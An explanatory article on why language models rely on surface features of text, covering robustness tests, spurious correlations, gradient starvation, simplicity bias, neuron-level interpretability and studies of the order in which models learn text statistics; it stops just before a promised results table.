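# Surface-feature sensitivity in language models: why training produces it and how neuron-level analysis can find it

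## What surface features and neurons are

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. After some further training, it can also answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Predicting the next word often requires some grasp of what the passage says, but often the spelling, wording, sentence pattern or layout is enough to predict it. Surface-feature sensitivity is the dependence of a model's answers on such properties of form. A model that relies on them can score well on familiar material and then fail when someone rephrases a question or changes one decisive word. Researchers study the problem by editing the input and comparing answers, and by examining neurons, the small units that do much of the model's computation.

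A surface feature is a property of a text's form that can change while the meaning stays the same: its characters, word choice, sentence pattern, position or layout. Contextual meaning is what a passage means in its context. It should stay the same when the passage is reworded and change when the content changes. The same words can mean different things in different contexts. For example, "The pitch was terrible" is about grass when said after a cricket match and about salesmanship when said after a meeting.

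### A test in two directions

To apply these definitions, a researcher edits a passage that settles a question, asks a competent reader whether the right answer has changed, and compares the reader's verdict with what the model does. A model is surface-sensitive if it is too sensitive to form, changing its answer when only the form has changed, or not sensitive enough to meaning, keeping its answer when a small change in form has changed the meaning.

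Suppose a model is asked whether a train left on time. It answers no when the passage reads "The train left twenty minutes late", but yes when the passage reads "The train set off twenty minutes behind schedule". The rewording doesn't change the correct answer, so the model is too sensitive to wording. Now suppose a lease says "The landlord must return the deposit unless the tenant breaks a window." The tenant breaks a window, and the model correctly answers that the landlord may keep the money. If the lease said "even if" instead of "unless", the landlord would have to return the deposit, so a model that gave the same answer would not be sensitive enough.

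Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue models for both of these failures. They made "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrasing or dropping stopwords, and "Should-Change" edits, such as turning "install" into "uninstall". One model answered technical-support questions, and they scored it on how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in real replies. Machine-written paraphrases of the input lowered the score from 5.94 to 4.25. Negating the main verb should also have lowered the score, but it stayed about the same, at 6.06.

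Their other case shows why a definition needs both directions. DynoNet is a model for a game in which two agents chat to find the one entry their private databases share. None of the edits that had worked on technical support had any effect on it, and further edits revealed that it ignored everything in the messages except the names of entities. A model that ignores its input can look robust because it passes any test made only of rewordings. Some definitions cover only rewordings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines robustness as correct behaviour under small changes that do not affect the meaning.

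More recent models show the same imbalance. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six leading models of the time 50 programming problems and ran the resulting code against each problem's original tests. When 90% of the problem text was removed but a descriptive function name remained, the models still passed in 85% of cases. When a one-word change reversed the task, such as "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. That figure probably overstates how often the models followed the change, since they failed roughly 8–15% of the problems before any edit, and a program can fail the original tests without solving the new task. However, a prompt that asks for a minimum under a function name that still mentions a maximum contradicts itself, and a programmer might hesitate too. Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder lowered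 pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points, so a good part of the models' apparent tolerance came from the function name.

Being too sensitive to form seems to be the lesser problem in stronger models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini scored at least 0.96 for stability on every family of meaning-preserving edits, while the much smaller phi4-mini fell to 0.47 on noisy input. However, averages can hide sensitivity. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, reports that swapping in easily confused words left every model's net accuracy nearly unchanged, although about fifty answers changed on each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds that changes also cancel out when meaningless pseudo-words are added. The two-way definition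 therefore applies to individual answers, and a stable average does not satisfy it.

Two sentences need to have the same meaning only relative to the question being asked, because the test compares answers. "She purchased a bicycle" is more formal than "She bought a bike", but a question about what she bought has the same answer either way. The probabilities of the two sentences can still differ. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that paraphrases are usually similar in meaning without being identical, and concludes that a language model has no reason to assign two paraphrases similar probabilities. This is right, since a good predictor of text should expect different words around a formal sentence than around a casual one. Automatic measures of semantic distance do not remove the need to judge whether two texts are equivalent for a given question, because different models give different results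 for how close the texts are, especially in specialised fields.

### Which correlations a model relies on

It is tempting to ask whether a model has learned correlations or meaning, as if it must be one or the other. Everything a model learns from text is statistical, including whatever it captures of meaning. That "unless" reverses a condition is itself a regularity in what people write after the word. The better question is which regularities a model's answers rely on and whether those hold outside the training data. (Whether relying on the right ones amounts to understanding is a separate dispute.)

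A spurious correlation here means a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that relies on such a link. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out correct answers to sums. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

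Statisticians often call any non-causal correlation "spurious", which is too broad here. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which correlate because both follow the phase of the moon. The correlation is not causal, since changing the tide would not make the night brighter, but it is stable and useful for prediction.

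Correlation with the label is also not enough to identify the harmful cues. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examined an earlier proposal that every correlation between a label and a single input feature, such as one word, is spurious. Using a small artificial grammar, he showed that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing the feature would not change the label, and can be uncorrelated with it even when changing the feature would. Almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are harmful.

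*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature, and the difference matters for any repair. If a classifier is trained to judge whether film reviews are favourable, a film's name may correlate with the verdict in the training set, and the classifier should ignore it. The word "not" also correlates with unfavourable reviews, but the verdict partly depends on it, so a classifier that ignored it would perform worse. The paper argues that features like "not" are the more common kind in language tasks.

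### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A rare word such as "unputdownable" may be split into four or five. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the end it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

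The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. It is how the vector for "pitch" comes to carry traces of the cricket match three sentences earlier. The MLP works on one position at a time and can use only what the residual stream already holds there. Before any attention has taken place, that is little more than the identity of the token, so the simplest job open to an early neuron is to respond to particular tokens.

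In its basic form the MLP takes the residual vector $r$ (normalised first, in practice) and computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. Written out for neuron $j$, the two steps are

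$$h_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot r + b_j), \qquad m = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_j h_j v_j,$$

with $w_j$ the $j$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_j$ the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$.

A neuron's input weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$ determine which residual vectors activate it, and $v_j$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For example, a ReLU neuron in a two-dimensional toy model might have $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $v = (0, 3)$. For $r = (1, 0)$ the weighted sum is $2 - 0 - 1 = 1$, so the neuron adds $(0, 3)$ to the stream. For $r = (1, 2)$ the sum is $-1$, so it adds nothing. In a real model, the added vector may raise the scores of certain next tokens directly, or it may change what later layers do. An investigator needs to know both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds, since a neuron that responds to a surface feature might add nothing that affects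 the answer.

Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP. Each neuron still has input weights and an output vector, but its activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. The activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as positive, and when it is negative, the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed.

Single neurons are worth inspecting, rather than just any direction in activation space, because the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Without $\sigma$, the MLP would be one matrix applied after another. Someone could rotate the hidden space, undo the rotation in $W_{\text{out}}$, and get the same outputs, so no set of axes would be special. With $\sigma$, rotating before the nonlinearity is not the same as rotating after it, so the neuron axes form what researchers call a privileged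 basis. This makes meaningful features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Arora and colleagues found evidence that the axes matter. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that could account for subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons, taken after the nonlinearity, than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. But agreement in templated sentences is a narrow task, and a neuron can be important to a task without being easy to describe.

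### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Responding to unrelated things can lower a model's prediction loss. In the paper's toy example, a model has a single on-off neuron to distinguish four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss drops to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

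Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons are so common. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept is assigned its own pair. When one concept is present, its two neurons fire and the pair identifies it, but each neuron belongs to three pairs and so looks polysemantic on its own. When two concepts occur together, all four neurons may fire, and it is then impossible to tell which two concepts are present. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks do store extra sparse features this way. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity,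 which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one proposed explanation for it. A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, as the toy neuron with two meanings is.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that attempts to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. The version used by Bricken and colleagues computes feature activations $f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)$ and then reconstructs the original activations as $h \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, which pushes most $f_i$ to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted 4,096 features, many of them much easier to describe than the neurons. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and nobody can interpret the remaining error. Arora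 and colleagues also note that learned features can split into narrower ones or fail to fire where a more specific feature fires instead. On their agreement task, neurons did about as well as SAE features and didn't require training a second network.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped propose superposition as the explanation, argued that the field had misread the evidence for it. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that reproduces much of his essay, gives his preliminary estimate for the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of cases have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He proposes instead that a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according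 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata's own example suggests why the definition is hard to settle. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so it ended up responding partly to spelling and partly to meaning.

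## Why training on text rewards surface cues

Training minimises only the error in next-token prediction, so it rewards any cue that reduces this error, even one unrelated to what the passage means. If a neuron detects the letters "iy", for example, those letters probably helped the model predict the next token at some point in training.

### Any predictive cue lowers the loss

At each position in the training text, the model gives some probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next. Its loss at that position is

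$$\ell = -\log p,$$

and training lowers the average of this quantity, the cross-entropy loss. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits: 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 1 if it gave that token a probability of one half, 2 if it gave it one quarter.

Suppose a bank ends every decision letter with "Your loan application has been", followed equally often by "approved" or "declined". Of the letters that decline a loan, 95% have a reference number at the top, for use in an appeal. Of the letters that approve one, only 5% do. A model that ignores everything above the last line can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that also uses the reference number can give the likelier word 0.95, and its average loss is

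$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}.$$

Using the reference number reduces the loss by 0.714 bits per letter, even though the number is not a reason to refuse a loan. Suppose the letter also describes the applicant's income and debts, and these determine the decision. A model that could weigh them would have zero loss on the last word. Training therefore favours this better rule, but once the model uses the reference number, the better rule can reduce the loss by only the remaining 0.286 bits.

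The same holds for any cue. Write $Y$ for the next token and $C$ for the cue. The lowest average loss possible without the cue is the entropy $H(Y)$, and the lowest possible with it is $H(Y \mid C)$. The difference is the mutual information

$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C) \ge 0,$$

which is zero only if the cue and the token are statistically independent. If the model already uses other cues, the same inequality applies to whatever $C$ adds to them. Meaning does not appear anywhere in the formula. A capital letter can lower the loss, and so can the language of a passage (to which a single neuron may respond) or a syntactic template, a frequent sequence of parts of speech.

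Using the reference number is correct for next-token prediction, because it helps the model predict this bank's letters. Relying on it becomes a problem when someone asks the model whether an applicant can afford the loan, or when the bank starts putting reference numbers on every letter.

### How one cue slows the learning of another

A model converts its scores $z_i$ for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the correct token, differentiating the loss (now with natural logarithms) gives

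$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y.$$

Training therefore pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and each wrong token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Every weight in the model is updated through these scores, so when the push on the scores is small, the weight updates tend to be small throughout the model.

Before the model uses the reference number, the correct word has a probability of 0.5, and the push toward that word is also 0.5. In a letter where the number predicts the correct word, using it raises the probability to 0.95 and reduces the push to 0.05. Anything else the model could learn from that letter, including how to weigh income against debts, then gets a tenth of the push it would have had.

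When the reference number misleads, the correct word has a probability of 0.05 and the push is 0.95. The average push over all letters is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, about a fifth of the original, and half of it comes from the one letter in twenty that breaks the pattern. Without these exceptions, the model's predictions from the reference number could approach certainty, and the push would shrink towards zero before the model had learned to use the rest of the letter.

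Researchers call this gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues analysed it formally in 2021. It depends on the network learning one cue faster than the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2024) distinguishes how reliably a cue indicates the right answer in the training data (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability).

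Availability alone can determine which cue a model relies on. For example, a linear classifier might have two inputs, one for the applicant's finances and one for the reference number, with both weights starting at zero. Both inputs predict the correct label for every training letter, but the first has values of $+1$ or $-1$ and the second $+3$ or $-3$. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the weight's effect on the score is also proportional to the input, so the reference number's contribution grows $3 \times 3 = 9$ times as fast. The reference number therefore supplies 90% of the score, however long training lasts. When the two cues conflict in a later letter, the classifier gives the label that the reference number predicts, even though the finances were an equally good guide in training.

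Surface cues tend to be more readily available in a transformer. A token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, whereas the model has to assemble an applicant's ability to repay a loan from several sentences, over several layers.

Shah and colleagues showed how extreme this preference can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They built artificial datasets in which simple and more complex features were each enough to classify every example. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight segments needed in a boundary between the classes. The trained networks could ignore every feature but the simplest. Language models may be less extreme, because real cues are rarely perfect and because the optimisers commonly used to train these models divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so smaller gradients do not slow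 learning in strict proportion.

Relying on a spurious cue can even accompany a better score on ordinary test data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied a linear model whose input has a core part, which determines the label apart from some noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. They measured reliance on the spurious part by keeping it fixed, replacing the core part with an unrelated one, and checking how much the model's output still varied with the original label.

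With enough data and no constraint on the weights, the expected reliance on the spurious part was zero. But practitioners usually add a penalty on the squared size of the weights to stop a model from fitting noise, and this penalty favours spreading weight across correlated inputs. A weight of 1 on the core part adds 1 to the penalty, while weights of 0.5 on each part add only $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ and give nearly the same predictions if the two parts nearly always agree. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and increases with the penalty. Someone who tunes a model on held-out data from the same source will therefore choose one that relies on the cue to some extent.

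They also showed that a simple kind of network with many random, fixed features behaves like a linear model with an added penalty, so the effect can occur even if nobody chooses to add one. The proofs assume linear or random-feature models and Gaussian data, and the experiments on real data used images. The results therefore establish that the trade-off exists, but not how large it is in a language model.

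### When a better rule is worth its cost

If surface cues come first, a natural question is how much data it takes for a model to move on to something better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it by treating learning as compression. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the right answers for $N$ examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting the answers, and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the answers from the rule's predictions. The expected length of the whole message, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

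$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe rule $p$, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example compared with the best possible predictor. The account assumes that a network settles on the rule with the shortest total message. With few examples, the description of the rule dominates and a crude rule wins. With many, the errors dominate, and an accurate rule wins however long its description.

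In the bank example, the reference-number rule costs 0.286 extra bits per letter and the finances rule costs none. If the finances rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter message once

$$N > \frac{10{,}000}{0.286} \approx 35{,}000 \text{ letters}.$$

These figures are only an illustration and do not come from the paper. They do show how much depends on the exceptions:

| How often the surface rule is wrong | Extra bits per letter | Letters needed before the better rule wins |
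|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.722 | about 14,000 |
| 5% | 0.286 | about 35,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 124,000 |
| never | 0 | no number is enough |

$N$ counts only letters of this kind, so a model trained on a huge corpus may still have seen too few examples of a particular pattern. If the surface rule is always right in training, more data from the same source won't favor learning the better rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits. A small network had to decide whether a digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour was much easier to learn but matched the right answer 75% of the time. The network relied on colour when it had few training images and on shape when it had many.

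To predict where the switch would occur, they estimated the description length of each rule. They trained networks on growing datasets in which only one cue was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had mastered the cue. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples, so it is partly true by definition that networks adopt simple rules first. The dataset size at which networks switch is a better test of the theory, because it also depends on how many bits each rule loses per example on the original data. Across all versions of the task, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts sudden switches, but the real ones were gradual, because a network can use a bit of both cues.

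In another experiment, more data made the network less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. They also coloured each image using one of two codes, which linked colours to labels in opposite ways and were equally common, so colour alone was useless. But a watermark at the edge of the image identified the code, and watermark and colour together determined the label. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. With little data, this was not worthwhile, and reliance on the shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, the network switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch.

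Less data therefore helps when the robust rule makes some errors on the training data and a more complicated, source-specific cue makes fewer. This may be the more relevant case for language models, although the experiments used small networks and no text. A model trained on trillions of tokens can learn complicated shortcuts, such as patterns specific to thousands of individual websites, as well as simple ones, so simplicity is not a reliable sign of a shortcut.

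Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has some of the information a complex rule requires, so further training on a specific task can reach the rule with fewer examples. If pretraining had cut the extra information needed for the finances rule from 10,000 bits to 1,000, about 3,500 letters would be enough. The same presumably applies to complex shortcuts, if pretraining has also supplied some of the information they require.

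### Which statistics language models learn first

The compression account suggests a rough order in which networks learn the statistics of text. The simplest useful statistic is how common each word is, or its unigram probability, which takes one number per word. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it, so it needs a number for every pair that occurs, and longer n-grams need even more. If networks learn the statistics that need the fewest numbers first, their predictions should resemble word frequencies early in training, then bigrams, and only later reflect anything that depends on the whole passage.

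In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They compared the models' predictions with word frequencies and bigram probabilities at about 200 points in training. All four models' predictions first approached the word frequencies, then moved away from them towards the bigram probabilities, and finally moved away from those too.

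The frequency phase appeared even where it made predictions worse. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over about 30,000 tokens, so a word rarer than one in 30,000, such as "lollipop", starts with more probability than its frequency justifies. Early in training, the models became worse than chance at predicting "lollipop" because they had learned that it was rare but not yet when to expect it. Frequency also accounted for 91–94% of the variation in when the models learned each of 611 common children's words, compared with 1% among children.

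The bigram phase is more surprising in transformers than in LSTMs. A transformer can attend to any earlier token, and these transformers started with random representations of position, so nothing in their design favoured the neighbouring word. Chang and Bergen suggest that the phase comes from the prediction task itself.

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) used 67 tests, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. At each stage of training, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They then compared the model's pattern of successes and failures with those of simpler models. At first it most resembled models that use the preceding words but not their order. Later it was closer to n-gram models, which do use word order, although this resemblance also peaked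 early and then declined. Models with different random starting weights or different sizes learned the 67 points of grammar in very similar orders.

Some of the models' scores on these tests fell during training. In one test, the correct sentence always has a word like "she" or "he" where the wrong one has "herself" or "himself", so a rule that always prefers the shorter pronouns gets full marks. The models did well on this test early in training and then got worse, probably because they were relying less on such simple preferences before they had learned the grammar. A model based only on word frequencies got every item right on 7 of the 67 tests and every item wrong on 8. A model can therefore succeed on a grammar test by using a surface cue.

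When a language model's predictions on ordinary text resemble those of an n-gram model, it is unclear whether the language model relies on word sequences or meaning, because n-grams partly reflect meaning. After "The landlord must return the", a table of word sequences and a competent reader would both give "deposit" as a likely next word. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by generating artificial text from n-gram models. Text from a bigram model contains realistic pairs of neighbouring words and no other structure. A language model that has learned only bigrams should predict this text as well as any model can, while one whose predictions depend on sentences being coherent should do worse.

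Versions of the Pythia models, a family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, were saved during training and scored on unigram and bigram text. On both kinds of text, the loss reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. At about two million tokens per step, the models had trained on roughly half a billion tokens by step 256. The rise suggests that the models were losing their fit to simple statistics as they learned more complex ones.

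The later fall in loss doesn't seem to be a return to the early state. Late in training, the largest model's loss declined over the course of each artificial passage, so the model was apparently inferring the kind of text from the passage itself. Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. In the smaller models, the loss tended to rise again late in training. On text from 3-gram and 4-gram models, the loss did not rise after its early fall, so the clearest evidence concerns only the simplest statistics.

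They also offer a reason for the order. For a single numerical input $x$ with average value $\mu$, a Taylor expansion of the expected loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] = \ell(\mu) + \frac{\ell''(\mu)}{2!}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{\ell'''(\mu)}{3!}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

Each term combines one statistic of the data (the variance, then the skewness, and so on) with the network's sensitivity to it. The factorials make the later terms small at the start of training, so learning the earlier statistics reduces the loss more. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent statistics for text. The argument that networks learn the earlier statistics first is informal and relies on the higher derivatives being well behaved at the start of training.

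Researchers tested the idea in image classifiers by editing pictures of one class so that the average colours of the pixels, and the correlations between pixels, matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one kind of network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected by chance. By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to these statistics.

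The broadest evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two different corpora. The models included transformers and two architectures that process text in sequence, Mamba and RWKV. The test words came from natural sentences that were not in any model's training data. In every group of models, the probabilities given to these words reached their peak correlation with unigram probabilities first, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. The researchers also trained the three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

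Michaelov and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in a model's log-probabilities could be explained by a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity to the words in its context. At the height of the frequency phase, these three simple statistics together explained 86–98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell but stayed above half, even for the largest model. Larger models moved further from the simple statistics than smaller ones and began to outperform them on standard benchmarks during this last phase. Yet all the models continued to give common words more probability than the 5-gram probabilities would justify, so word frequency, the earliest statistic they learned, still affects the finished models.

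The similarity measure mostly reflects topic, because it compares a word with the average of the words around it and ignores their order. In the lease from the previous section, replacing "unless" with "even if" would hardly change it. So although the measure's influence appeared in the first phase and lasted throughout training, this doesn't show that meaning influences the model early.

Much larger Mamba or RWKV models might behave differently, because those in the study had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about two billion tokens. A correlation with n-grams also does not show that a model computes them internally. The evidence for an early surface phase is still strong, since it comes from several methods with different weaknesses, and Belrose and colleagues' experiments with artificial text rule out the most obvious alternative.

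### Broad classes before narrow ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (June 2026) appear to find the reverse in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*. They conclude that transformers learn the most abstract patterns first and the most local ones last. If so, models would start with something like grammar and only then learn how particular words are used.

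The researchers invented a language in which every sentence has a word from class M, then one from N, one from P and one from Q. Each class has 40 words. N, P and Q each divide into halves, and the halves of P and Q divide again into quarters. These subclasses restrict each other, so a word from a given quarter of P can precede only words from the matching quarter of Q. An extra word with no grammatical role comes at the start or end of the sentence, so that a word's position alone doesn't identify its class. They trained 100 very small transformers on this language and tracked which words the models predicted for the Q position.

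The models first learned that some Q word had to follow, then narrowed this to the correct half of the Q words, and finally to the correct quarter. Early on, one model's 40 most probable words were exactly the 40 Q words, but in mixed order, so it gave some combinations that never occur higher probabilities than others that do. The same progression appeared when the researchers reordered M, N and P.

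The conflict with the n-gram studies is mostly about terminology. In those studies, "local" means nearby in the text, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for a narrow class of words. They use "abstract" for a broad class of words, regardless of meaning (the invented words have none). In their main version of the language, the P word immediately before the gap is enough to identify the correct quarter of Q. Every stage they observed, from the broadest class to the narrowest, would therefore be part of a bigram phase in the n-gram studies' terms.

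The word-frequency phase could hardly have appeared, because the design makes all the M, N, P and Q words equally common. The experiment's results do agree with the compression account. The language has 170 words, so knowing that a Q word comes next narrows 170 options to 40 and saves about 2.1 bits compared with guessing evenly among all the words. Each later division halves the options and saves 1 more bit. The broad rule is simpler and saves more bits, and the models learned it first. Their small size may have strengthened the effect, since each model represented every word with only four numbers, which leaves little room for fine distinctions.

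Wang and colleagues make one claim that conflicts with the n-gram evidence. They are certain that a large language model cannot begin by learning how pieces of words combine into words and then learn the grammar. Their experiment gives little support for this because its invented language has no fixed word pairs. In English, "Angeles" follows "Los" so reliably that a model can predict it much better by learning this one pair, without knowing anything about nouns or place names. The early bigram phase in models of real text suggests that they learn many such pairs well before they master the grammar.

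## Testing whether a model's answers depend on surface features

A model may not rely on a surface cue even if the cue predicts the right answer throughout its training data. An investigator should therefore test whether the model's answers depend on the cue before searching for neurons. Many neurons respond to the form of a text, and most of them do no harm. For example, a model has to register that a passage is in French in order to continue it in French. Investigators need a measured failure before they can look for a neuron that explains it, and they should later compare activations on the inputs that produced the failure.

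### Building inputs in pairs

The test starts from a suspected cue. In the bank's letters, the cue was a reference number, which appeared on 95% of refusals and 5% of approvals. A researcher could write some letters that describe strong finances and some that describe weak ones, and produce each letter with and without the number:

| Finances | Reference number | Correct answer | Effect of the cue |
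|---|---|---|---|
| weak | present | declined | helps |
| strong | absent | approved | helps |
| weak | absent | declined | misleads |
| strong | present | approved | misleads |

A model that relied only on the finances would do equally well on all four groups, whereas one that relied only on the number would be always right where the cue helps and always wrong where it misleads. The gap between accuracy where the cue helps and accuracy where it misleads therefore measures reliance on the cue. An ordinary sample of the bank's letters would barely reveal this reliance, because the cue is right 95% of the time and a model that used only the number would score 95%. For the same reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

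Each description of an applicant's finances appears both with and without the number, so the difficulty of the description cannot account for the gap. Without this pairing, the misleading letters might also be longer or harder to read, or differ in some other way.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a well-known test of this design for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used three rules of thumb. The first is that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there, so "The tenant paid the landlord" would imply "The landlord paid the tenant". The second is that any unbroken run of words in a sentence follows from it, so "The tenant behind the landlord shouted" would imply "The landlord shouted". The third is that any complete phrase or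 clause in a sentence follows from it, so "If the tenant left, the landlord repainted" would imply "The tenant left". These rules often work on ordinary examples, so HANS includes many cases where they fail. Models trained on a standard inference dataset, including BERT, a leading model of the time, did very poorly on those cases.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a similar failure involving syntactic templates, the frequent sequences of parts of speech mentioned earlier. They suspected that models learn to associate a sentence pattern with a domain, or subject area, and then answer from the pattern. To test this, they wrote five types of prompt:

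| Prompt type | Example | Sentence pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | original | original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | original | kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | original | broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | original | broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | changed | kept |

A model that still answers "France" to the antonym or disfluent prompt may be responding to the sentence pattern. For a fuller test, each prompt type also needs a cross-domain version, which asks about the same fact in a sentence pattern from another domain.

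Shaib and colleagues first created the association themselves. They took facts from a dataset based on Wikipedia, where each fact links a subject to an object by a relation such as country, genre or occupation. They gave each relation its own sentence pattern, with deliberately neutral wording. The country pattern, for example, produced "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The training set had 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects and 17 relations. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly released models, on this set and checked whether the models could supply the missing object. In the cross-domain condition, a country fact might appear in the genre pattern, as in Paris "evidently shares an established relationship with" France.

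The scores below are for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2. Each cell gives accuracy with the fact's own pattern, followed by accuracy with another domain's pattern.

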